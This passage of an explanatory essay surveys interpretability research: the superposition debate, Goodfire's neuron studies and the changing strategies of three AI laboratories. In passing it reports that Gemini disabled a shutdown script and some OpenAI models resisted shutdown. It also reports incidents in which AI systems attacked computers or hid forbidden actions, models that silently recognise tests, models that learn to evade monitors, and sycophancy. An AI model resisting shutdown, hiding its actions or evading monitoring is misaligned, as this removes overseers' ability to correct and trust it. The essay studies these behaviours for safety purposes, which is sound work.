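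Cammarata warns that these numbers depend on what counts as "one thing" and on which activations are weak enough to ignore. A neuron that responds strongly to Donald Trump responds weakly to his associates and to campaign hats. Another responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and steam engines. A tool also labeled the Titanic neuron with some unrelated functions because it looked only at the preceding text. In many of those cases, the neuron was predicting that the next word would be "boat". Counting only strong activations, Cammarata estimates from small samples that about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures. The essay includes a single score mainly because early readers felt lost without one.

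Counting poles instead of neurons also makes the result look better. If each pole had an independent 90% chance of having one main function, both poles of a neuron would meet that standard only 81% of the time. A neuron with two unrelated functions, one at each pole, would count as two successes.

### The companion paper

Goodfire published a more technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, on 10 November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, named three results that would have counted against neurons. Neurons might have no identifiable roles of their own, they might respond strongly to too many different things for a short description to cover, or people might be unable to describe them precisely enough to predict their activity.

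The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer in this design divides its neurons into groups called experts, and a component called the router chooses a few experts for each token. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations raised the model's loss by 2.9%. If the normal loss were 2, it would rise by 0.058, and the model would typically give the correct next token about 6% less probability.

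Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons activated each neuron and which later ones used its output, and grouped these uses into roles. Most neurons had a single role, or one role that accounted for nearly all of their effect. The researchers acknowledged that some neurons really are polysemantic.

Finally, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Three tests used the descriptions:

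- A judge model distinguished text that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- Simulated activations repaired 73% of the damage from ablating a neuron, as a share of the most that such a repair could achieve. This applied only where the neuron was strongly active.
- Text written from the descriptions activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

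The third result is the most impressive, because a wrong description would seldom lead to a record. The 95% figure is less impressive, because random text is easy to rule out. Suppose a neuron is strongly active on one passage in 1,000, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time both on those passages and on the rest. For every 1,000 passages, the judge would flag about one correctly and 50 wrongly. A harder test would use passages that nearly match the description, such as passages about other ships for the Titanic neuron.

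*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that people want interpretability for surprising behaviour, so descriptions should work on unusual text. The post suggests testing descriptions on jailbreaks, nonsense, system prompts, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also proposes a simple baseline test of whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does.

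### A smaller share of more neurons

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, extended the first of these results to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. The study fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model needed for each token. In every family of ordinary models, larger ones needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needed rose about 20-fold:

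| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Both sides can cite these figures because the falling share bears on whether neurons are specialised, while the rising number bears on whether people can follow what a model does. At one second per neuron, a person would need about four hours to look at every neuron the smallest Gemma model uses for a single token, and more than three days for the largest.

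Neither figure is a test of superposition, because a model could use few neurons at a time while each neuron served several unrelated functions. In the toy example, overlap is useful precisely because the features are seldom active. The fixed limit of 2.9% may also exaggerate the trend. Larger models start with a lower loss, so the same percentage allows them a smaller absolute increase.

inneratom-ai found two further reasons for caution about the companion paper. Goodfire's model has one shared expert that is always on, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. Counting it raises the share of neurons kept from about 8% to about 18%, or to 12% if the researchers rank all the neurons together. The router may also make neurons look more specialised than they are. If it sends an expert only text about cooking, a neuron that would respond to both whisks and bridges will look like a cooking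 neuron. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the tokens with a standard clustering method made neurons look almost as selective as the router did. The study had not yet checked Goodfire's model, where the router's choice depends much less on the token.

A defender could answer that a neuron that never receives text about bridges is, in practice, a cooking neuron. That is reasonable for ordinary use but less reassuring for safety, because an unusual prompt might lead the router to send the expert text it doesn't normally receive.

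### What neurons write

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written outside Goodfire in Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined what neurons contribute to a model's output instead of what activates them. Each neuron contributes by adding a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to the information that passes between layers. In about 1% or fewer of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

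A neuron can respond to seemingly unrelated inputs and still have a simple effect on the output. One neuron in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B responds to both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the Gospel of John, and in both cases it promotes the output "John". An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention the name.

This is stronger evidence than another result from Goodfire would be, because Anthropic's researchers had done the most to develop superposition and had less reason to want it to fail. If neurons held arbitrary mixtures, we would expect their fixed outputs to contain unrelated concepts much more often. But the result depends on the tool Shone and Dunlap used to interpret the outputs, which might miss a second concept. They also found that changing a fact usually means changing many neurons. These neurons generally stand for concepts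 related to the fact, so a fact can be spread across many neurons and still be readable.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* reports that neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Sparse autoencoders had also performed worse than trained classifiers in a similar earlier comparison.

### Superposition between the layers

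Superposition could be absent from a model's neurons but present elsewhere in the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream, at least in models that use most of their capacity. The residual stream is the running list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to.

The residual stream is much more crowded. In GPT-2 small it has 768 numbers per token, and 36,864 neurons across twelve layers write to it. These neurons can't all write in perpendicular directions, so their signals overlap. Two random directions in a 768-dimensional space typically overlap by about 0.036. If a later neuron reads a signal of strength 1 while 100 unrelated neurons are active, their overlaps typically add up to about 0.36, which is tolerable. With 1,000 unrelated neurons active, the total is about 1.1, which is larger than the signal.

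Linsefors argues that if neurons also held overlapping features, there would be too much of this interference, and correcting it would probably take more resources than the overlap saved. Linsefors also cites Goodfire's parameter decomposition, which found fewer active components in these layers than there are neurons. If each neuron served several unrelated functions, one would expect more components than neurons. This is weaker support than the argument from interference, because the method's training penalizes extra components.

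If Linsefors is right, Cammarata's claim is mostly correct for neurons but doesn't make networks easy to read. Turner and colleagues explain that even perfectly clean units have to communicate through the crowded residual stream, so the weights can show a strong connection between two units that are never active together. A researcher who read a circuit straight from the weights would include many such connections. Goodfire's own chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, makes a similar distinction in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. He describes the neuron layers as fairly sparse and tractable but expects researchers to need other tools for the residual stream and for attention.

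### The replies

Cammarata's essay got an enthusiastic reception online, where an OpenAI researcher called it an important moment in the history of science. The specialists in MIT Technology Review's coverage were less enthusiastic, according to a summary of it, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of ARC objected that it gives the public an unrealistic picture, and said that anyone understands less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall outlook.

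Potts has also written favourably about the field. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), written for a meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic organised, describes rapid technical progress and a growing number of successes. The word "hunch" was also close to the essay's description of itself as a working hypothesis, and the companion paper had not yet appeared.

Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be right, because someone can understand most of a network's parts without understanding what they do together. Hilton's team had run into the same problem with its 432-parameter network, where good descriptions of some neurons did not yield the network's accuracy. Cammarata accepted that some readers had taken the claims too far, and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

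Goodfire sells interpretability, so it has a commercial interest in a result that makes models look understandable. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI had discussed acquiring Goodfire or forming a partnership with it, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. But Goodfire had also promoted the older view. Its chief executive, Eric Ho, discussed breakthroughs in resolving superposition with sparse autoencoders in Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*. Goodfire's commercial interest is a reason to discount its optimism, but it doesn't explain why the company would change its theory.

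### Six years without a recheck

The car-to-dog circuit appeared in 2020, but the public correction came only in 2026, from one of the people who had found it. The superposition hypothesis probably discouraged researchers from checking sooner. Once they expected neurons to mix unrelated features, they took a neuron nobody could explain as confirmation rather than as a reason to suspect their tools. The low scores of 2023 then looked like independent support, although the same weakness in the tools could have produced them.

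Sparse autoencoders also let researchers continue without settling whether the superposition hypothesis was true. In 2020, superposition was an auxiliary hypothesis that protected the claim about features from neurons that didn't seem to fit it. By 2024, much of the field's work depended on superposition, so it had become more like part of the hard core. Researchers tested whether one autoencoder was better than another, but few of those tests could have shown that neurons didn't need to be decomposed.

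The original standard of evidence was uneven too. *Zoom In* gave seven arguments for its curve detectors but only one example of a circuit in superposition. Asking for a second example would have taken little effort and might have exposed the problem years earlier.

Some researchers had kept studying neurons. Tigges and colleagues cite a series of neuron studies from 2021 onwards, and inneratom-ai credits the research group Transluce with showing in November 2025 that circuits built from neurons can be small and faithful. In 2024, Daniel Tan had objected that nobody had ruled out the alternatives to superposition. These doubts were public, but they didn't lead anyone to publish a new analysis of the two original examples.

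### Better tools or an easier standard

The reported share of interpretable neurons rose from 1.7% to 90% in three years, but the two figures come from different models, tools and definitions. Better tools clearly account for some of the change, because earlier methods missed the fireboats and the word "boat" that were already in the networks.

The standard has also changed since 2020, when researchers expected a neuron to stand for something like "car". A neuron can now pass if it detects a shape, adds the same word in unrelated contexts, or has one main function and some related ones. Researchers also examine positive and negative activations separately and give less weight to weak ones. Most of these changes are defensible, especially considering a neuron's effect on the output, but each one makes a neuron more likely to pass.

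Researchers could separate the two causes by scoring the same neurons with the old and new tools, each under both the old and new standards. They would also need a control with a known answer, such as fake neurons made by mixing the strongest examples from two randomly chosen neurons. The same agents would score these along with real ones. If the agents found one main job for most of the fakes, the 90% figure would be weak evidence. If they rejected nearly all the fakes and still accepted 90% of the real poles, the standard would be unlikely to explain the result. Tigges and colleagues already run a related check by comparing neurons with random directions, and inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test the 90% claim.

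Even that would not settle whether superposition exists in neurons. Under the hypothesis, a later part of the network can recover a feature from a combination of neurons that each mean something else. The most direct test is therefore to look for more circuits like the one Cammarata has withdrawn. Researchers would pick features that no single neuron represents, change only the combination that seems to carry each one, and see whether later neurons respond as if that feature had changed. The Arabic-script entry in Bricken and colleagues' autoencoder would be a good first case, since no single neuron matched it closely.

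A few clear cases of superposition would show that Cammarata's claim is too strong. Few people have looked for them so far, and finding none would be informative only if the search could detect superposition where it exists. Researchers could check this by first running the search on small networks trained to use superposition, such as the toy models of 2022.

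## Three laboratories draw different conclusions

Researchers may need years to settle whether neurons are in superposition, but laboratories must decide what to work on much sooner. By December 2025, the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all knew that published circuits explained only part of what a model does, and that autoencoders had performed worse than simpler methods on several practical tasks. DeepMind's team stopped aiming for full reverse engineering, while Leo Gao of OpenAI argued for pursuing it more rigorously. A year later, Anthropic's team announced that it too had shifted its priorities, towards research that could help with safety sooner.

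### DeepMind's proxy tasks

The DeepMind team explained its decision in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Asked whether it was just giving up, the team answered, "Maybe? In a strictly technical sense yes". It was dropping complete reverse engineering but keeping its original purpose of helping artificial general intelligence (AGI) turn out well. AGI is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

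The field's practical successes had come from very incomplete understanding, and a nearly complete account of a model still seemed far out of reach. It seemed to the team that a network has some clear structure, which explains the main features of its behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. Researchers had succeeded with the clear structure but made little progress on the rest. Models had also changed, and in a talk the next day Nanda said that researchers could now study things like a model's awareness of being tested, which had not been possible a year earlier.

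The team replaced its old aim with a procedure for choosing and running projects:

1. Researchers choose a long-term goal that matters for safety, which the team calls a North Star. An example is stopping future models from recognising tests. They can't usually study this goal directly, because it concerns systems that don't exist yet.
2. They choose a proxy task that they can measure on today's models, such as making Claude Sonnet 4.5 stop treating a test as a test.
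3. They try the simplest methods first, including prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, probes and steering. They develop something more elaborate only if these fail.
4. They keep checking whether the proxy still tracks the goal, and change it if it doesn't.

The team judges a proxy by whether success on it would change your mind about how close you are to the goal. Reconstruction error fails this test, because nobody could say what a lower error would make possible. A benchmark for lie detectors could fail it too. A detector that caught only models writing something like "I should lie now" might get a perfect score and still miss a model that deceived people strategically.

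A method should be likely to succeed on the proxy if it is real progress and unlikely to succeed if it isn't. This is close to Popper's demand for risky predictions, but it leaves a lot to judgement. A team that likes its method may too easily believe that success on the proxy would be evidence of progress. The DeepMind researchers recommend that teams regularly look for flaws in their own proxies, which should help, though outsiders would probably look harder.

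Their investigation of a model that resisted being shut down shows why they start with simple methods. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro maths problems in a computer terminal and told it that the machine would shut down before it had finished them all. Gemini could disable the shutdown script, and sometimes did so even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused by two instructions it could not both follow, rather than trying to preserve itself. When the researchers changed the prompt to say that shutting down took absolute precedence, Gemini always complied.

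The researchers tested their explanation by changing the prompt, and did not need to look at activations. The model's written reasoning alone would have been weak evidence, since it can be misleading. The explanation may not apply to other models, because Palisade, another research group, found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction.

The new strategy also changes which problems researchers should pick. The team no longer assumes that toy models, tiny language models such as GPT-2 small, or models with planted faults are useful places to start, because results on them may not carry over to advanced models. Researchers can still study such models if they have a convincing goal and proxy task. By this standard, the many studies of the indirect-object circuit would have needed a better justification than convenience.

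### Gao's case for stricter measures

Later the same month, Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, made a personal case for continuing with full reverse engineering. Gao compared it to using a debugger, a tool that lets programmers see what a program is doing as it runs. Programmers who would otherwise print a few values at a time and guess the rest may discover at once that several of their assumptions were wrong. Gao thought full reverse engineering would matter most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, for example when a model might be scheming.

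Gao also expected AGI to look very different from current models. Developers who find a safety method by trial and error can't tell when it will stop working. If they understand why it works, it is more likely to keep working on new systems, or they are at least more likely to get some warning before it fails.

Gao wrote that the strictest measures anyone can devise give every existing technique "a score of precisely zero", and took this as a sign that the field has plenty of room to measure progress. One strict measure is whether a model performs as well as before when researchers replace its activations with the ones that people's explanations predict. Another is whether a circuit passes causal scrubbing, or a successor to it, without any loss of performance.

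A measure that gives every method zero can't show which method is better. Researchers therefore have to use a weaker measure until they do well on it, then move to a stricter one. OpenAI's sparse-circuit work took one such step when it stopped supplying the circuit with the sentence's template. Its circuits were also much smaller than the indirect-object circuit, which has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels in all. Gao's team could explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. Gao acknowledged that the comparison is uneven, because the team had built its models to be easier to interpret. Gao also acknowledged that neurons picked at random from those models are much harder to understand than the ones in the published circuits.

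Redwood Research's explanation of its bracket-checking network scored 72% on causal scrubbing, but it would have scored below zero if the baseline had been a program that ignored its input. "Precisely zero" may therefore be less of an exaggeration than it sounds. Redwood's team took results like these as a reason to leave interpretability, while Gao took them as a reason to stay.

Researchers can use Gao's rule to recognise progress, but not to decide when to stop. They could keep passing slightly stricter tests for decades without getting near a complete explanation of a large model. Gao accepted that full understanding might not be possible, and called pursuing it a big bet with a big payoff. The next, more concrete target was an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model. Studying it might teach researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

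Researchers also have little incentive to meet stricter measures, because a paper that explains a behaviour more rigorously than an earlier paper did looks no more impressive. Gao's remedy was for the field to value rigour more, but nobody has shown how to bring that about. Shlegeris had already given a similar reason for the neglect of causal scrubbing.

One reader of Gao's post objected that full human understanding is unattainable, and considered three versions of the aim:

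- **A person understands the whole system.** The world is very detailed and AI systems pick up much of that detail, so a person could not hold it all in mind.
- **A person can answer any particular question, given enough time.** To be certain of an answer, the person would still have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the network that makes it wrong.
- **A person can give answers that are fairly reliable but not certain.** This is more realistic, but backup heads and heads that work against the right answer make even this hard in practice. The reader also saw little difference between this version and DeepMind's pragmatic approach.

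The objection to the second version seems right if the answer has to be certain, but engineers rarely need certainty. The third version still leaves a choice between studying mechanisms in depth and using whatever solves today's task. The reader wanted both kinds of work to continue, partly because research on mechanisms seemed more likely to apply to very different AI systems.

Another reader defended Gao's aim by pointing to a limit of pragmatic methods. If developers use a monitor's warnings to decide how to train a model, the model may end up evading the monitor instead of behaving better. A deeper understanding might let developers correct the cause of the bad behavior and be harder for a model to evade. However, it would have to come in time. This reader considered a line of research promising if it could produce results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI.

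### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic's team had long pursued the aim Gao defended. In December 2026, Lindsey reported that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the previous year. The team now gives more weight to research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to new ways of describing what models do at different levels of detail.

The difficulty of the old aim is only part of the explanation. Lindsey reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text has gone better. Most of the other reasons concern new demand and would have applied even if reverse engineering had been going well.

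Developers want interpretability partly because they may be losing an easy way to monitor models. They can often catch problems by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, developers will have to examine the network's internals to find it.

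The team has also had to investigate real incidents, including some in which AI systems attacked people's computers or tried to hide forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was responding to when it acted, and Anthropic wants to explain this publicly. The company also wants to predict how training will shape a model's later behaviour.

The best example of the new work is a tool that Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced in May. It uses two copies of the language model under study. The first turns a list of activations h into a written description, and the second has to reconstruct the activations from that description alone:

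h → description → ĥ

Training adjusts both copies to make the reconstruction ĥ as close as possible to h. The descriptions are sentences that people can read directly, unlike a sparse autoencoder's dictionary entries.

During Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, researchers using the tool found cases in which the model apparently believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and they checked these findings with other methods. In an automated test in which AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the tool did better than the baselines. These agents could succeed without access to the model's training data, whereas the semantic search that did so well in the earlier hidden-goal audit required it.

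A familiar weakness of the tool is that training rewards reconstruction rather than truth, so the two copies could pass information through details of the wording that readers misunderstand. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, although nothing in the training directly required them to be accurate or easy to understand. They also acknowledge that the describing model might add conclusions that the activations do not contain, and that nobody can tell which part of the activations led to which part of the description.

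Anthropic has kept basic research on how models think and how they generalise from their training, and its researchers still publish on methods. Two months before the announcement, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, described an improvement to the Jacobian lens, a method for reading the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. A Jacobian is a table that shows how much each output would change if each activation changed slightly. The original lens averages the tables from N positions in a large body of text:

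J = (J₁ + J₂ + … + J_N) / N

Some positions give very noisy results, which spoil the average. The improved lens sorts the activations into clusters, calculates a table for each cluster, and adds the tables using learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discard the bad clusters. In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's tests, the improved lens more reliably found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

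### What each laboratory gave up

The three decisions look more alike when one separates the method, the assumptions about networks, the programme and the goal:

| | DeepMind's team | Gao | Anthropic's team |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Method** | Stopped prioritizing sparse autoencoders in March 2025 | Moved from autoencoders for ordinary models to training sparse models | Put more effort into translating activations into text |
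| **Assumption that networks have parts people can understand** | Kept for the clearest structure, doubted for the long tail | Kept, though training may have to create such parts | Not withdrawn, but the text tool depends on it less |
| **Programme of full reverse engineering** | Gave up as its own aim | Kept | No longer the main focus |
| **Goal of safer AI** | Kept | Kept | Kept |

DeepMind's team and Anthropic's therefore gave up the programme or made it a lower priority, without declaring its assumptions false. DeepMind's researchers said that the field should keep pursuing reverse engineering as one bet among many, and that they would welcome a complicated method if it worked on a proxy task.

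Much of the disagreement stems from different expectations about future AI. DeepMind's team thought the first truly dangerous systems would probably resemble current language models, so lessons from today's models should apply to them. Gao expected AGI to be very different, which would make understanding why a method works more valuable than having one that works now. Someone who accepts all the evidence about autoencoders and circuits could still side with either, depending on how similar they expect future systems to be to current ones.

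The decisions weren't independent. Lindsey and Marks commented on a draft of DeepMind's post, and Lindsey and Nanda commented on a draft of Gao's. Anthropic's team knew DeepMind's arguments well when it changed course a year later, so the two laboratories' departures are weaker evidence against the programme than two independent judgements would have been.

Anthropic's decision is also weak evidence that reverse engineering was going badly, because new demand could explain it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the incidents and the decline in monitoring gave the team an 80% chance of changing its priorities if reverse engineering was going well, and a 95% chance if it was going badly. An outsider who thought there was a 50% chance it was going badly should raise that only to about 54% after learning of the decision. DeepMind's decision is more informative, because its team could name a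 specific prediction about autoencoders that had failed.

### Whether the failure was foreseeable

Seven months before DeepMind's post, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argued that the whole approach rested on a mistake. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following every molecule, and psychologists don't explain behaviour neuron by neuron, because in complex systems countless weak interactions produce patterns that are easier to study at a higher level. Hendrycks and Hiscott thought large AI models were such systems, and that nobody had shown that the models' reasoning consists of steps people can understand.

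They also argued from size. A modern model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might take up a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If such a short explanation captured what the model does, developers could presumably build a far smaller model that did the same. This is a strong argument against a single short explanation of the whole model, but a much weaker one against short explanations of particular behaviours, since an explanation of how a model closes quotation marks doesn't have to account for the rest of the model.

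Their point about unusual cases is harder to answer. A short explanation keeps the general pattern and drops the exceptions, where safety failures often occur. For example, people who studied the Alignment Research Center's 432-parameter network learned a good deal about how it finds the right answer but could not account for its errors.

In August 2025, Potts answered several kinds of sceptic, including those who argue that neural networks are too complex to understand. Potts replied that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and biologists have not given up on those. But people designed only the training procedure, and Shai had already pointed out that excellent access to networks had not produced the understanding one might expect. Potts saw the possibility that current methods will fail as a reason to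 look for better ones.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also listed methods that had caused excitement and then disappointment. In one study of the language model BERT, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron, but the pattern disappeared when they used a different collection of text. DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, used for one task. The components worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

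The list makes the record look worse than it was. It includes a finding that saliency maps hardly changed when researchers randomised parts of a network, but other saliency methods passed that test in the original study by Adebayo and colleagues. Hendrycks and Hiscott concluded that returns had been "roughly nonexistent", while Potts gave examples of interpretability research that improved AI systems. In 2013, for instance, Zeiler and Fergus used a new way of tracing a network's decisions to find a better image classifier. The discovery of induction heads later helped researchers design new kinds of language model.

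Potts went further and counted any close study of how networks learn as interpretability, including informal studies guided by intuition. This broad definition makes the field's contribution to AI look large, but it does little to defend mechanistic interpretability in particular. On safety, Potts largely agreed with the critics. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter users excessively, people noticed from its behaviour, traced the causes informally and fixed them by changing its later training and its instructions. As far as the public knew, nobody had needed to analyse the model's circuits to do this. Potts had no success story in safety, and advised the field to put less effort into it.

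The work on Sonnet 4.5 later that year was closer to such a story, but it partly supports Hendrycks and Hiscott. They recommended representation engineering, which studies and changes patterns of activity across many neurons without first identifying the parts that produce them. Subtracting the difference between two prompts' activations from a model's activations is one such method. Hendrycks helped develop representation engineering, so he was promoting his own alternative in the essay, but that alternative has since fared better than full reverse engineering.

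The two approaches can also overlap. A reader of the essay described an experiment on a small language model that researchers had trained on the *Meditations* of Marcus Aurelius. The researchers removed 15 autoencoder features connected with that training, one at a time, and 13 of the removals hardly affected the model's predictions. When they instead grouped features that tended to be active together, they found five groups, three of which had two to seven times the effect of the strongest single feature.

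After DeepMind's announcement, a longtime sceptic of the field commented that the outcome was "entirely foreseeable". The sceptics deserve some credit for predicting it, but ambitious research usually misses its aims, so someone who always predicts failure will often be right. Their argument from complexity also doesn't explain the particular failures well. For example, it gives no reason to expect a sparse probe to do worse than an ordinary one on unfamiliar prompts.

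### What short-term tasks can crowd out

DeepMind's team had conceded that its time limits might make the field miss some important discoveries. In an invented example, a field has 100 projects, of which 99 are worth 1 each and one is worth 300, but nobody can tell which one until it has run for ten years. A rule that stops any project without practical results after 18 months could keep all the small gains and still lose three quarters of the total value. But if dangerous AI arrives in three years, the large gain would come too late to matter.

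The reader of DeepMind's post who raised the case of Newton and Darwin also worried that much of AI safety research is now aimed at small reductions in risk, and that newcomers may never learn that anyone hoped for a real science of intelligence. Another participant answered that most progress comes from small improvements, and that not everyone thinks safety requires understanding intelligence from first principles. Both may be right, because researchers can make steady progress on the risks they can already measure while nobody prepares for the ones they can't.

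yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post, makes a different objection. Researchers can ask whether they have learned something real about a model, or whether their method improved a chosen measurement. Pragmatic interpretability is supposed to do both, but the measurement is easier to see and soon becomes the only form of progress that counts. Researchers who study a model's internals have extra work to do, yet they have to compete with people who only prompt the model. The projects that survive are then the ones that beat the baseline, whether or not they explained anything.

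yogesh uses Anthropic's tool for describing activations as the main example. Nobody can trace a description back to a mechanism, so the tool does little for understanding. It may also fail at monitoring, if it describes thoughts the model never had. The first criticism seems right, but it's too early to accept the second, since the tool beat the baselines in an audit and other methods confirmed some of what it found.

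DeepMind's team had anticipated part of the objection. A proxy task can test understanding, for example by having researchers find a hidden goal or predict the result of a new experiment. The field's older measurements, such as reconstruction error, had also replaced understanding as the goal. So the danger comes from relying on a poor proxy for too long, and a team that doesn't practice pragmatic interpretability could make the same mistake.

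### Urgency, money and reputation

Evidence is only one reason laboratories change research direction. Anthropic had to investigate its incidents however well reverse engineering was going, and few companies would keep their specialists on a ten-year problem in the meantime. DeepMind's team also cited the possibility that AGI is near. This kind of urgency is a good reason to change what people work on, but it isn't evidence that the old work was failing.

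Money can influence interpretability research in several ways. Hendrycks and Hiscott complained that attention to the field depended too much on the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers close to them. Amodei had described a commercial reason to invest in it. Mortgage lenders, for example, are legally required to explain their decisions, so they can't use models that nobody can explain. He also wrote that Anthropic would try to gain a business advantage from interpretability. OpenAI's talks with Goodfire, which The Information reported, suggest that other large companies may be willing to pay for it.

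DeepMind's researchers denied that they had changed strategy to prove themselves useful to Google, and said they had a lot of freedom to choose their work. Outsiders can't check this directly, but the researchers' account is fairly credible. People outside the big companies had been recommending a similar strategy for years, and in announcing the change the researchers admitted that much of their 2024 work had gone into the wrong measurements.

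A research programme is slow to change when people have built careers on it. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, part of an online survey of AI safety research, estimates that the field has the equivalent of 100 to 200 people working full time. Their skills and reputations are tied to reverse engineering, and some would have to start again if it ended. DeepMind's team tried to make changing direction easier by arguing that the skills carry over. People who have spent years investigating networks know how to deal with misleading evidence, which is useful even when they only read a model's written reasoning.

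Prestige also affects which methods researchers choose. DeepMind's researchers noticed a strong bias, including in themselves, towards exciting and intellectually satisfying techniques. Hendrycks and Hiscott thought the field attracted mathematically minded people who want a complete and tidy account of AI. The commenter who called the failure foreseeable also blamed excessive admiration for a few leading researchers. These claims are plausible, but a preference for elegant explanations isn't evidence that the explanations are wrong, and sceptics also have tastes and reputations that could bias them.

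The same commenter thanked Nanda for announcing the change, because "Most people pivot quietly." If so, the public record omits many cases where researchers abandoned a method or an aim. Outsiders then see the new projects but can't tell whether a team dropped the old ones because of unfavorable evidence, a loss of funding or boredom.
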